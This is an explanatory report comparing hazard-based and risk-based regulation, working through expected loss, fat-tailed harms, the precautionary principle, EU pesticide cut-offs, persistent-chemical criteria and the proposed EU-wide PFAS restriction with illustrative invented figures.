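# Hazard-based and risk-based regulation of technologies with rare but potentially unlimited harm

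## Hazard, risk and what sets a rule in motion

Hazard-based and risk-based regulation are two ways of deciding when the law should restrict a technology. A hazard-based rule applies to something because of the harm it can cause. If a chemical can cause cancer, for example, the rule covers it however few people are exposed to it. A risk-based rule applies when the estimated risk, meaning how likely the harm is and how large it would be, is too high. European food law contains both kinds of rule.

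The choice between hazard-based and risk-based regulation matters most for technologies whose worst outcome is rare, may never have happened, and has no obvious upper limit. Examples include industrial sites that store large amounts of poison or explosives, gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a wild population), and the most capable AI models. A regulator can estimate the odds of injury from ladders or cars by counting past injuries, but for these technologies there may be very little to count.

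### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is the intrinsic capacity of a thing to cause harm, regardless of how likely that harm is. Exposure is how much of the hazard reaches people or the environment, how often and for how long. Risk is the likelihood and size of the harm from a hazard, given the exposure to it. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, gives the example of a tiger in a zoo enclosure, which is able to kill but unlikely to. BfR also warns that "hazard" and "risk" have no standard definitions and that disciplines differ widely in how they use them. This report uses them as risk assessors do. The Scientific Steering Committee, in *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*, written for the European Commission, ties risk to exposure "under defined conditions". A risk estimate therefore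 applies only to particular circumstances, even though the hazard is present in all of them.

Safeguards such as the zoo's fence reduce the risk without changing the hazard. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote this as a rough equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, and concluded that more safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes but never zero.

Hazards also vary in degree. In *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy*, Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) split the degree of hazard into severity, which is how bad the effect is, and potency, which is how little of the substance it takes to produce that effect. For example, cancer is more severe than a skin rash, and one lethal poison may be far more potent than another.

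Suppose there are two such poisons, with invented numbers for illustration. One microgram of the first kills an adult. A laboratory keeps a gram of it, a million lethal doses, in a sealed flask behind filters and locked doors. Its engineers estimate the chance of a leak at one in 100,000 a year and expect a leak would kill ten people. The second poison is a million times weaker, so an adult would have to swallow a gram to die of it at once. But the drinking water of a city of a million people contains traces of it, and long exposure gives each resident a one-in-100,000 chance of dying from it in any year.

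| | Toxin in the flask | Toxin in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Dose that kills an adult | 1 microgram | 1 gram |
| Who comes into contact with it | Ten people, if the flask leaks | A million people, every day |
| Chance per year | 1 in 100,000 that the flask leaks | 1 in 100,000 that a given resident dies |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 × 1/100,000 = 0.0001 | 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 |

The toxin in the water poses 100,000 times as much risk as the toxin in the flask, although it is a million times less potent. A regulator who looked only at hazard would start with the laboratory, while about ten people a year continued to die in the city.

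### Expected loss and its blind side

The bottom row of the table is an expected value: the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Where the outcomes are losses, with *p* for the probability of each and *x* for its severity, the formula is

expected loss = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the practice of calling this number "the risk" to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. This is now the word's standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's expected benefits with its expected costs, usually in money, uses the same calculation.

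Under this formula, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected loss as one certain death. Many people feel that the two are different, and a regulator may want to give extra weight to avoiding the catastrophe, but the formula does not include such a weight.

Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula misleading for this reason. They defined risk as the full answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what damage it would do. That answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. In a footnote, they defined hazard as the same list without the probabilities. An analyst can use the list with probabilities to draw a curve showing, for every level of damage, the chance of at least that much. They regarded the whole curve as the risk and the expected loss as only its average.

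The engineers' average for the flask covers only an ordinary leak that kills ten people, although the flask holds a million lethal doses. Suppose the entire gram could also reach a million people, perhaps through sabotage. If the odds of that are one in a million a year, it adds one expected death a year, which is ten thousand times what the ordinary leak adds, even though it is ten times less likely. If the odds are one in ten thousand, it adds a hundred expected deaths a year, and the flask is now a worse risk than the water. No laboratory has been running long enough for anyone to distinguish between those two odds from its records.

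A probability distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get larger. City populations have a fat tail, while human height has a thin one, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

Unbounded severity means harm for which no upper limit can be set with confidence. The curves in the Reactor Safety Study levelled off towards what Kaplan and Garrick labelled the "maximum possible damage". The harm from the flask also has a maximum, because a gram contains a million doses, whereas an organism that reproduces has no fixed number of doses.

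Deep uncertainty is a state in which analysts cannot agree on, or defend, the probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an engineer can treat a machine part's failure rate as known if the part has a long, well-documented service record, but has only experts' estimates for a new type of part. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that certain AI technologies are more uncertain still, because neither the probability nor the impact of their bad outcomes can be calculated. Whether such a category exists is an old disagreement that affects a good deal of regulatory policy. Kaplan and Garrick would have rejected the category, because they held that probability measures a state of knowledge, which makes a shortage of data a reason to use it.

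### The trigger and what it sets off

Any rule consists of a legal duty or prohibition and a trigger, which is the property or number that brings the duty or prohibition into force. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) separates the factors that prompt a decision to act from the choice of measure. The measures it lists range from funding research or informing the public to a total ban.

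The trigger for a rule may be a hazard, such as a substance's ability to cause cancer. It may also be a quantity that stands in for a hazard, such as the tonnes of chlorine on a site or, for a compute threshold, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. A third kind of trigger is a risk threshold, a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm, which requires someone to estimate the risk before the rule can apply.

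Hazard triggers come in three kinds, and the flask can illustrate them all. Suppose a legislature picks out every toxin that kills at a dose of less than ten micrograms.

A law might use a hazardous property as a cut-off, banning anything that has the property, with narrow exceptions. A laboratory could then not keep a toxin with that property, even behind filters and locked doors. The European Union's pesticide law has such cut-offs for some active ingredients.

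Lawmakers might instead write a rebuttable presumption, which treats a thing as dangerous until its maker shows otherwise. The laboratory could keep its flask only after proving that its containment works. Approval systems for medicines and food additives work this way. The European Commission describes them as reversing the burden of proof, because the law deems the substance hazardous from the start and the business that wants to sell it has to do the scientific work.

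The legislature might instead choose a screening trigger, which starts an assessment but does not determine the regulator's decision. The laboratory would have to report the flask and submit it for study, and the regulator would then decide based on the results.

These rules differ when the evidence on containment is inconclusive. Under a cut-off, nobody consults that evidence. Under a presumption, the laboratory loses because it has not proved its case. Under a screening trigger, the regulator must still decide, without guidance from the trigger.

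All three rules start from the same hazard, yet one ends in a ban and another in a full calculation of risk. Much of the dispute between "hazard" and "risk" confuses what triggers a rule with what the rule then requires. Introducing a journal symposium on the subject in *Editorial*, Alemanno (2011) asked whether regulators should ban or phase out substances with an inherent ability to cause harm, or examine whether the harm is probable. That question pairs hazard with prohibition and risk with assessment, which leaves out rules under which a hazard triggers an assessment.

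The labels are also unreliable in use. Fry finds no agreed definition of "risk-based" regulation and gives European meat inspection as an example of it. The supposed risk there is the presence of certain bacteria, such as *Salmonella*, and a positive finding sends the animal or carcass for further examination. In the terms above, that is a screening trigger set on a hazard. ChemSec, a campaign group, argues in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* for putting hazard at the centre of the law, but its approach also considers exposure. Regulators would assume exposure in advance for widely used products, whereas a specific risk assessment would calculate it for each use.

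Doe and colleagues trace the controversy to yes-or-no classification. They argue that when a scheme sorts chemicals only into hazardous and not hazardous, the decisions that follow also tend to be a simple choice between banning and allowing them. They propose grading hazards by severity and potency instead. This would help where toxicologists can measure both, but it would help less when nobody can put an upper limit on a hazard's severity.

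### Errors and precaution

Any trigger will sometimes restrict something safe (a false positive) or permit something harmful (a false negative). Scientists guard mainly against false positives because they do not want to announce a nonexistent effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that practical decisions can call for the opposite priority. If there is some doubt about an aircraft engine, it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off and find it faulty.

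The precautionary principle applies that reasoning in law. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not delay cost-effective environmental protection because scientific proof is incomplete. They should apply this approach as far as their capabilities allow.

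The Rio principle's wording is milder than its reputation. It rules out one excuse for delay but does not mention bans, and the word "cost-effective" implies a comparison of costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the legal principle covers cases where scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect a danger but cannot yet show conclusively that it exists, so it does not recommend caution in general. The European Commission adds that the right response may sometimes be to do nothing. The principle therefore bears on how early a rule may start to apply but leaves open what the rule should then do, so supporters of a cut-off, a presumption or a screening trigger can all appeal to it.

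### Three positions and four questions

Regulators and their critics hold three positions. Some would estimate the risk first and restrict a technology only when the estimate justifies the cost. Others would act on the hazard alone, at least for the worst hazards, arguing that as long as a hazard exists, an unforeseen chain of events may release it. A third group would treat the hazard as enough reason to start an assessment but not enough to decide its outcome.

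Advocates of hazard-based and risk-based regulation disagree on four questions. The first is whether expected value can still guide a decision when losses have a fat tail, so that a single remote scenario may outweigh everything else in the sum. The second is which rule should replace it if it cannot. Kaplan and Garrick disagree with those who believe in deep uncertainty about the third, which is whether anyone can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened well enough to base a law on it. The fourth is how much harm each approach has done by mistakenly restricting safe things and letting harmful ones through.

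## The case for calculating the risk first

Many toxicologists, safety regulators and economists believe a regulator should estimate a technology's risk before restricting it. They argue that hazards are too common for a hazard alone to justify a ban. *The Risk Versus Hazard Debate* (Chakraborty, 2012) reports a panel discussion in Oxford at which Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, said that acting on hazard alone could lead to bans on petrol, cars and even computers. Another panellist, the lawyer Mark Tyler, cited a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that flew out of a ground and hit someone in the road. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the mere possibility of injury was not enough, because "life would be almost impossible" if people had to guard against every risk they could foresee.

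The alternative is to control exposure to the hazard, as the fence does for the zoo's tiger. Dave Bench, then chief scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, told the panel that regulators can do this even for hazards they do not fully understand. They have to calculate the risk to know how much control is enough.

### From a rat study to a daily limit

A chemical risk assessment has four steps. Suppose a company wants to sell a new fungicide for apples and wheat (the numbers below are invented).

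The first step, hazard identification, establishes what harm the fungicide can do. Toxicologists give it to rats and find that it damages the liver. They also ask whether it could do the same in people, since some effects in rodents depend on biology that humans do not share.

The second step is to find out how much it takes. The toxicologists give groups of rats 0, 5, 50 or 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day for two years. They see liver damage at 50 and 500 but none at 5, so 5 is the "no-observed-adverse-effect level". They then divide it by an uncertainty factor of 100. This consists of a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats, and another factor of ten because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person should be able to consume every day for life without harm:

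5 mg/kg ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg per day

Under some regulatory systems, assessors add a further factor if the effect is especially severe, such as a birth defect.

The third step is to estimate exposure, which requires knowing how much fungicide remains on food and how much of that food people eat. For other products, assessors have to imagine how people behave. In its *Survey and Health Assessment of the Exposure of 2-year-olds to Chemical Substances*, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency built "realistic worst-case" scenarios in which toddlers suck on products, touch them and breathe in their vapours.

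The last step, risk characterisation, is to compare the exposure with the acceptable intake. For example, apples and apple juice might contain 1 mg of the fungicide per kilogram, and bread 0.5 mg.

| | Adult, 60 kg | Toddler, 12 kg | Toddler, 12 kg, who drinks a lot of juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From apples | 200 g: 0.2 mg | 200 g: 0.2 mg | 200 g: 0.2 mg |
| From bread | 200 g: 0.1 mg | 100 g: 0.05 mg | 100 g: 0.05 mg |
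| From apple juice | none | none | 500 g: 0.5 mg |
| Total per day | 0.3 mg | 0.25 mg | 0.75 mg |
| Per kg of body weight | 0.005 mg | 0.021 mg | 0.063 mg |
| Share of acceptable intake | 10% | 42% | 125% |

The adult and the first toddler are well within the limit, but the toddler who drinks juice exceeds it. That child still takes in only about an eightieth of the dose that caused no visible harm in the rats, so exceeding the limit does not mean that the child will fall ill. Because the calculation shows that the problem is with apples, the regulator could lower the amount of residue allowed on them, or make farmers wait longer between spraying and harvest, and leave the use on wheat alone. A regulator who knew only that the chemical was toxic to the liver would have had no basis for choosing any of these options.

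### What the calculation takes for granted

*Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks* (Leonelli, 2022) notes that uncertainty can enter at every step. In the second step, for example, the assessors assumed a threshold, a dose below which the fungicide has no effect. They could instead have assumed that the chance of harm is proportional to the dose, so that no dose is entirely safe, and the same rat data could then have given a very different answer.

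Bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics, shows how far a calculated limit can move. In 2006 the European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable daily intake of 0.05 mg/kg, the same as for the imaginary fungicide. According to ChemSec, it cut the limit by a factor of ten in 2015 and by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023, when its experts concluded that current exposure put consumers of all ages at risk. If the 2023 limit is right, the original was too high by a factor of 200,000, which is more than any customary uncertainty factor would have covered. Toxicologists can fairly answer that the assessors corrected the limit as evidence came in, but people went on consuming BPA during the 17 years this took.

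Exposure estimates also assume that people follow the instructions. Some low-energy light bulbs in Sweden contain mercury, and Stockholm University's *Risk before hazard* explains that regulators accept the risk because a bulb is harmless unless someone crushes it and breathes in the fumes. Bulbs do break, so a good assessment has to include broken ones. The same problem arose with the weedkiller paraquat. The European Commission approved it after finding that farm workers' exposure would stay within the acceptable level. Leonelli recounts that Sweden challenged the approval in court, using studies that cast serious doubt on this finding, and won.

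An assessor also has to know how a substance reaches people. ChemSec argues that assessors often can't know this, because exposure continues from the factory through years of use to waste and recycling, and nobody knows where all hazardous chemicals are in use. PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, spread through waterways and build up in the food chain. These problems weaken Bench's claim that controlling exposure works even for poorly understood hazards. Controlling exposure works if the regulator knows the routes of exposure and can close them, as in a sealed plant, but it works much less well for something that spreads by itself.

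Regulators can estimate risk before they have perfect data. The Swedish Chemicals Agency advises countries without detailed exposure measurements to begin with rough information, such as how much of a substance companies make or import and what people use it for. It also warns that exposure varies with local working conditions, waste management and climate. A finding that a chemical's use is safe in one country may therefore not be valid in another, although a finding that it causes cancer is valid everywhere.

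### Potency and the problem with two boxes

The risk school's main scientific complaint is that hazard classes group very different chemicals together. Doe and colleagues distinguish three levels at which regulators can record a hazard.

| Level | What the regulator records | Where regulators use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the chemical can cause the effect at all | Cancer, genetic mutations and reproductive harm |
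| 2 | A band, usually one of three to five, for how severe or potent it is | Acute poisoning, skin and eye irritation |
| 3 | A dose of little or no concern for that particular chemical | Acceptable daily intakes |

Cancer is their main example of what goes wrong at level 1. According to the European Union's own guidance, the amount needed to cause tumours in animals varies by a factor of up to a billion between substances. Yet a law based only on whether a substance is a carcinogen treats the strongest and weakest carcinogens alike.

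Some schemes look more finely graded than they are. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies agents as "carcinogenic", "probably carcinogenic" or "possibly carcinogenic" to humans according to the strength of the evidence. A weak carcinogen that has been thoroughly studied can therefore go into a higher group than a powerful one that scientists have barely studied. In 2019 the agency renamed its programme, replacing the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" with the identification of carcinogenic "hazards", which it had already been doing under the old name.

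Doe and colleagues accept a yes-or-no class as scientifically justified in one case, when no harmless level of exposure can be found. ChemSec believes this is true of many of the worst substances, including those that cause cancer or disrupt hormones. Doe and colleagues reply that some carcinogens work only by first poisoning tissue, so a dose too low to poison it will not cause cancer. Even if two carcinogens both lack a safe dose, one may be a million times more potent than the other, and a regulator with limited time should deal with the more potent one first. One of the ten authors works for the pesticide maker Syngenta, which has an interest in the outcome, but the billionfold range does not depend on the authors' judgement.

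### What a ban gives up

A ban also takes away a product's benefits. Brominated flame retardants, for example, may harm health, but they also make sofas and televisions less likely to catch fire. A regulator who looks only at the hazard overlooks this protection against fire. Chakraborty notes that decisions based on hazard alone largely skip impact assessment, in which officials compare the advantages and disadvantages of their options.

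People also have to replace whatever is banned. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2017), an article based partly on interviews with European officials, reports that scientists have often studied the alternatives much less than the chemicals they would replace, so a ban may exchange a known risk for an unknown one. This is a good reason to assess the substitute too, but it does not show that the substitute is usually worse.

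Cost-benefit economists want to weigh all of these effects in one calculation. American law largely takes this approach. In 1981 President Reagan ordered federal agencies not to regulate unless the benefits outweighed the costs, and in 1993 President Clinton softened the test, requiring only that the benefits "justify" the costs. The American pesticide statute allows a product unless it has "unreasonable adverse effects", and whether an effect is unreasonable depends partly on the economic benefits of using the pesticide.

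An acceptable daily intake is of little use for this kind of calculation. A regulator can use it to judge that 42% of the limit is fine and 125% is not, but not to estimate how many people would fall ill at either level. According to Leonelli, the US National Research Council recommended for this reason in 2009 that assessors replace thresholds with models in which risk rises steadily with dose.

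Suppose the fungicide causes cancer in this way and adds a one-in-a-million lifetime risk for each of ten million people. We would then expect ten extra cases. If halving the residues would prevent five of them and cost farmers $500 million, each case prevented would cost $100 million. An economist would probably say that the money could save more people elsewhere.

Leonelli objects that this method is no more neutral than the alternatives. Protecting people only as far as the benefits justify the costs is a value judgement, and so is protecting them further. The calculation also does not show who gains and who loses. In the example, farmers save the money and other people get the cancer. Later American orders allow agencies to consider fairness and effects that they cannot quantify, but Leonelli finds it very hard to tell how much difference this has made. Still, a regulator who refuses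 to do the calculation also trades money against lives, without knowing how much money is being traded for how many lives.

### Rare catastrophes in the same sum

Acceptable daily intakes do not apply to explosions, so supporters of risk-based regulation rely on expected value to assess disasters. They see no need for a separate method, because expected value already gives heavy weight to a small probability of a very large loss.

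If a chlorine plant has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill a million people, its expected toll is ten deaths a year. A government that values preventing a death at $10 million should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year to remove the danger, even though the odds are about 99 to 1 against the accident happening in the next thousand years. The plant becomes a priority because of the size of the possible loss, without anyone having to declare it a special case.

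The government can also use the sum to decide how much to spend on safety. Halving the chance of the accident is worth $50 million a year, so a safety system that does this is worth buying for $20 million but not for $200 million. A rule that any possible catastrophe must be prevented would set no limit on spending, and would give the government no way to choose between two catastrophes when it could afford to prevent only one. The sum should also include the harm from closing the plant, which might be terrible. Cities use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and without it, dirty water could cause an epidemic.

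This argument is strong if the one-in-100,000 figure is roughly right. As with the toxin in the flask, the answer depends on odds that nobody can check against past accidents. If the engineers have overlooked a way for the accident to happen, their total leaves it out, however many people it would kill. Critics add that when losses have a fat tail, the sum may not settle on a usable number.

### Choosing hazard or risk to suit

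The last complaint is about politics. For *Risk versus Hazard*, Löfstedt (2011) interviewed 45 regulators, policymakers and industry representatives in eight EU countries, as well as officials at the European Commission, and closely examined BPA and the flame retardant deca-BDE. He found no agreement on when regulation should be based on hazard and when on risk. Britain leaned more towards risk-based regulation than Sweden did, and agencies within the same country disagreed with one another.

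Löfstedt suspects this is partly deliberate. As Doe and colleagues summarise his argument, countries use hazard-based rules to ban chemicals that do not matter to their economies and risk-based rules to keep the ones that do. Bench told the Oxford panel that hazard-based rules are also easier for politicians to sell to the public.

Sweden often favours strict rules on chemicals, but it has an exemption for some fish from EU limits on dioxins and PCBs, two groups of toxic pollutants. Fatty fish from the Baltic Sea quite often exceed these limits. According to the Swedish Food Agency's *Dioxins and PCBs in Swedish food*, the exemption has covered larger herring, wild salmon and several other fish since 2002. The Swedish Food Agency (2013) calculated that keeping it for herring could, in the worst case, put thousands more children and young women above the tolerable intake.

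Regulatory decisions that seem inconsistent can have a good-faith explanation. Canada banned BPA from baby bottles because it might be harmful, but refused a wider ban on the grounds that ordinary exposure was safe. Scientific American's *The Messy (and Risky) Ways That Governments Try to Manage Risks* presents the first decision as hazard-based and the second as risk-based. But a careful risk assessment could have led to both, because babies are small and may get most of their food from a bottle.

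Löfstedt's interviews are better evidence that regulators are inconsistent than that they are protecting their industries, since officials are unlikely to admit to protecting them. Requiring a risk assessment would not prevent such protection, because a government that wants to keep a chemical can choose a threshold model and an optimistic estimate of exposure. Outsiders find these choices hard to challenge. When campaigners in Britain disputed how the Health and Safety Executive estimated bystanders' exposure to pesticides, the High Court ruled against the regulator, but the appeal court held that the choice of model was up to the regulator. The case took three years and, as Chakraborty reports, cost taxpayers £2 million.

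### Europe and America behind the labels

US and EU authorities both carry out all four steps of a risk assessment for pesticides. Leonelli therefore calls the common view that the United States regulates risk and the European Union regulates hazard a myth, at least for pesticides. The EU has hazard cut-offs for the worst active ingredients, but Leonelli reads them as rebuttable presumptions, because a company can overcome them by showing that exposure will be low enough to rule out harm. Other ingredients go through a full assessment and receive an acceptable daily intake. American law, for its part, does not rely on cost-benefit analysis alone, since the general standard for pesticide residues in food is a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

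Karlsson (2011), in *Bridging the Risk-Hazard Divide*, also thinks people exaggerate the division. Few supporters of risk assessment object to labelling carcinogens as carcinogens, and few supporters of hazard-based rules reject a risk assessment once it exists. In practice, agencies and politicians usually consider both hazard and risk.

The methods are therefore more similar than the labels suggest, but the results differ. Leonelli cites figures of 692 approved active ingredients in the United States and 468 in the EU. American limits for residues in food are often higher, sometimes twice as high and sometimes a thousand times as high.

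Much of this gap comes from how much protection each side wants. In the fungicide example, the first toddler would stay within the acceptable intake even if apples contained 2.75 mg per kilogram. If farmers could protect their apples while leaving only 0.5 mg per kilogram, European regulators would set the limit there, because EU law calls for the lowest residue compatible with good farming, even when a higher one appears safe. They could agree with the Americans about every number in the assessment and still set a stricter limit.

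The two systems also respond differently when an assessment is inconclusive. Leonelli finds that American regulators generally need firm proof of a hazard, and of how it would cause harm, before they restrict a product. The US Environmental Protection Agency can register a pesticide conditionally while some data are missing, if it considers unreasonable harm unlikely. European authorities may treat the same missing data as a reason to refuse approval.

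## Acting on the hazard alone: the chemical rules

European pesticide law refuses approval to active ingredients when data are missing. It also bars some of the most dangerous ones even when the data are complete and a risk assessment might have found their use safe. The cut-off criteria are in Annex II of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), which states that it is based on the precautionary principle. The lawyer Nicolas de Sadeleer (2021), in *Glyphosate as an active substance authorized under EU pesticide regulations*, describes the regulation as a shift from a risk-based to a hazard-based approach.

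### The pesticide cut-offs

A company that wants approval for an active ingredient must send a member state a dossier showing that the ingredient meets the law's criteria. The assessors first check whether it causes mutations, cancer or reproductive harm, and whether it persists in the environment. If it fails, they stop without working out a daily limit or estimating how much of it people would eat.

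The cut-offs for mutations, cancer and reproductive harm use the EU's general hazard classes for chemicals. A substance is in category 1A if it is known to have the effect in people, and in 1B if scientists presume it does, mostly from animal studies. Category 2 is for substances that scientists only suspect of having the effect, and it does not bar approval. The table gives the cut-offs as the European Parliament and Council adopted them, with the two exceptions.

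| Property that bars approval | Exception if exposure is negligible? | Exception for a serious danger to crops? |
|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations (1A or 1B) | No | No |
| Causes cancer (1A or 1B) | Yes | Only for 1B substances with a safe dose |
| Harms reproduction (1A or 1B) | Yes | Only for 1B |
| Disrupts hormones in people | Yes | Yes |
| Disrupts hormones in wildlife | Yes | Yes |
| Persists and builds up in the environment | No | No |

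"Negligible exposure" has a narrow meaning for human health. Users must apply the product in a closed system or in some other way that rules out contact with people, and residues in food must stay below a default limit, normally 0.01 mg per kilogram. Roland Solecki, then head of pesticide safety at BfR, doubted in *Regulatory aspects of developmental toxicology and endocrine effects* (2018) that these conditions are enough, because workers and bystanders may still come into contact with a product used in a closed system, and because the default limit is too high for very potent substances.

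The toddler in the fungicide example weighs 12 kg and eats and drinks 800 grams of apples, bread and juice a day. If these contained 0.01 mg of pesticide per kilogram, a level the law treats as negligible, the child would take in 0.008 mg a day, or about 0.0007 mg per kilogram of body weight. This is just over 1% of the fungicide's acceptable intake. But if the pesticide were 500 times more potent, with an acceptable intake of 0.0001 mg/kg, the same residues would give the child nearly seven times the limit.

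The second exception is for emergencies. Suppose a beetle is destroying Europe's potatoes and only a hormone-disrupting insecticide can stop it. The applicant must document that nothing else, including non-chemical methods, would work. Regulators may then approve the insecticide for up to five years, on condition that users keep exposure to a minimum. Any country that allows it must also draw up a plan to phase it out.

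Leonelli's description of the cut-offs as rebuttable presumptions therefore fits only some of them. The maker of a carcinogen can try to show that nobody will come into contact with it, but neither exception applies to mutagens or persistent pollutants.

Regulators also need a definition of the hazard before they can act on it. The 2009 regulation gave the European Commission until December 2013 to propose scientific criteria for identifying hormone disruptors, and the final criteria for pesticides did not apply until late 2018. Until then, regulators had to treat any substance suspected of causing both cancer and reproductive harm as a hormone disruptor.

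### Persistent substances in three laws

The absolute cut-off for persistent substances uses criteria that also appear in REACH, the EU's main chemicals law (2006), and the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent organic pollutants (POPs) such as DDT and PCBs.

All three measure persistence by half-life, the time it takes for half of a substance to break down. They measure build-up in living things by the bioconcentration factor, the ratio of the concentration in a fish to that in the water around it. If water contains one microgram of a chemical per litre and the factor is 5,000, a kilogram of fish will contain five milligrams.

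| | PBT: persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic | vPvB: very persistent and very bioaccumulative | POP: persistent organic pollutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 60 days in the sea, 40 in fresh water | Over 60 days | Over 2 months |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 180 days in the sea, 120 in fresh water | Over 180 days | Over 6 months |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days | Over 6 months |
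| Bioconcentration factor | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Further condition | Toxic | None | Travels long distances |

A substance counts as persistent if any one of its half-lives is above the limit. It is toxic for this purpose if, for example, long exposure to less than 0.01 mg per litre harms aquatic life. The hazard class for very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) substances has no toxicity test, so a chemical can fall into it before anyone has found that it harms anything.

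The three laws attach different consequences to these properties. Under the pesticide regulation, any of the three classes is a cut-off.

REACH can require companies to obtain an authorisation for each use of a PBT or vPvB substance. For many other hazardous chemicals, a company can obtain authorisation by showing that it keeps exposure below a safe level. REACH does not allow this for PBT and vPvB substances, on the grounds that nobody can estimate their long-term effects and long-term exposure reliably enough. The company must instead show that there is no suitable alternative and that the benefits to society outweigh the risk. This works like a presumption against use that the company can rebut, though not with evidence of a safe dose.

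The Stockholm Convention uses the criteria to screen substances for further review. It also requires evidence that the substance may cause harm. An expert committee then writes a risk profile, considers possible control measures and makes a recommendation, and the member countries decide. A lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop a proposal from going forward. The negotiators included long-distance travel because these chemicals had accumulated in the Arctic, where people had hardly used them, and no Arctic country could solve the problem by regulating its own factories.

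### Why the level keeps rising

The scientific case for treating persistent substances differently comes from a simple equation. Each year, factories and products release some of a substance into the environment, and a fixed share of what is already there breaks down:

change in stock per year = release − (*k* × stock)

Here *k* is the share that breaks down, which is about 0.69 divided by the half-life in years. At first the stock is small, so little breaks down and the stock grows. As it grows, more breaks down each year, until the losses equal the releases and the stock levels off:

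final stock = release ÷ *k* ≈ 1.44 × release × half-life

The next table shows what happens if industry releases 100 tonnes a year of four imaginary chemicals.

| Half-life | Stock after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 24 tonnes | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 years | 721 tonnes | 1,398 | 1,441 | 1,443 |
| 1,000 years | 997 tonnes | 4,914 | 9,661 | About 144,000 |
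| Never breaks down | 1,000 tonnes | 5,000 | 10,000 | No limit |

Suppose that each chemical is harmless until its stock reaches 2,000 tonnes. Industry can go on releasing the first two chemicals forever. The chemical with a half-life of 1,000 years passes the limit after about 20 years, and halving the releases would only delay that to about 41 years. To stay under 2,000 tonnes permanently, industry would have to cut its releases by almost 99%, to 1.4 tonnes a year. The chemical that never breaks down would eventually pass the limit at any constant rate of release.

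The regulator also cannot correct a mistake by stopping releases later. If all releases end after 50 years, only 3% of the chemical with a ten-year half-life remains another 50 years later, compared with 97% of the one with a thousand-year half-life.

The equation treats the environment as one well-mixed tank. In practice, a chemical may sink into deep sediment, where few people or animals are exposed to it, or collect in one town's groundwater, where its concentration rises much faster than the average. The equation also leaves out how much harm a given stock does. Glass, for example, lasts for thousands of years but isn't toxic. Persistence makes exposure grow for as long as releases continue, though it is not itself an injury like cancer. If a substance turns out to be harmful, the harm will have been growing too.

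### PFAS

PFAS nearly fit the bottom row of the table. The bond between carbon and fluorine that makes them useful in non-stick pans, raincoats and firefighting foam also makes them extremely hard to destroy. According to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*, some of them outlast every other synthetic substance, and they would remain in the environment for generations even if all releases stopped today. The only way to remove them from waste is to burn it at very high temperatures in special plants.

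Regulators have mostly dealt with PFAS a few at a time, and companies have often replaced a restricted one with another that is also hazardous. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts the number of known PFAS at about 10,000, of which industry makes and uses more than 1,400. Even at one a week, regulators would need about 27 years to assess those 1,400. The report found that the EU was among the first to act against harmful PFAS but that many are still unregulated.

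In 2023, five national authorities therefore proposed restricting the whole PFAS family under REACH. The proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals, according to *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. The risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) adopted its final opinion in March 2026. According to ECHA (2026), the committee confirmed that PFAS persist, accumulate and move easily through the environment and that some damage health, and found existing controls insufficient.

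A second committee looked at costs and benefits. Nobody knows how many illnesses a tonne of PFAS will eventually cause, so economists who assess very persistent substances usually treat the quantity released as a stand-in for the harm and compare uses by the cost of preventing each kilogram of release. If giving up PFAS cost €50 per kilogram in ski wax and €50,000 in heart implants (invented figures), the use in ski wax should clearly end first, even though neither figure measures illness.

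The proposal therefore includes exemptions (derogations) for particular uses. The draft opinion supported targeted derogations, but the law firm Covington's *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026) reported that the two committees wanted to remove or shorten many of those in the original proposal. Environmental groups wanted few exemptions, with strict time limits, and EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) called on policymakers to apply the precautionary principle where uncertainty remains.

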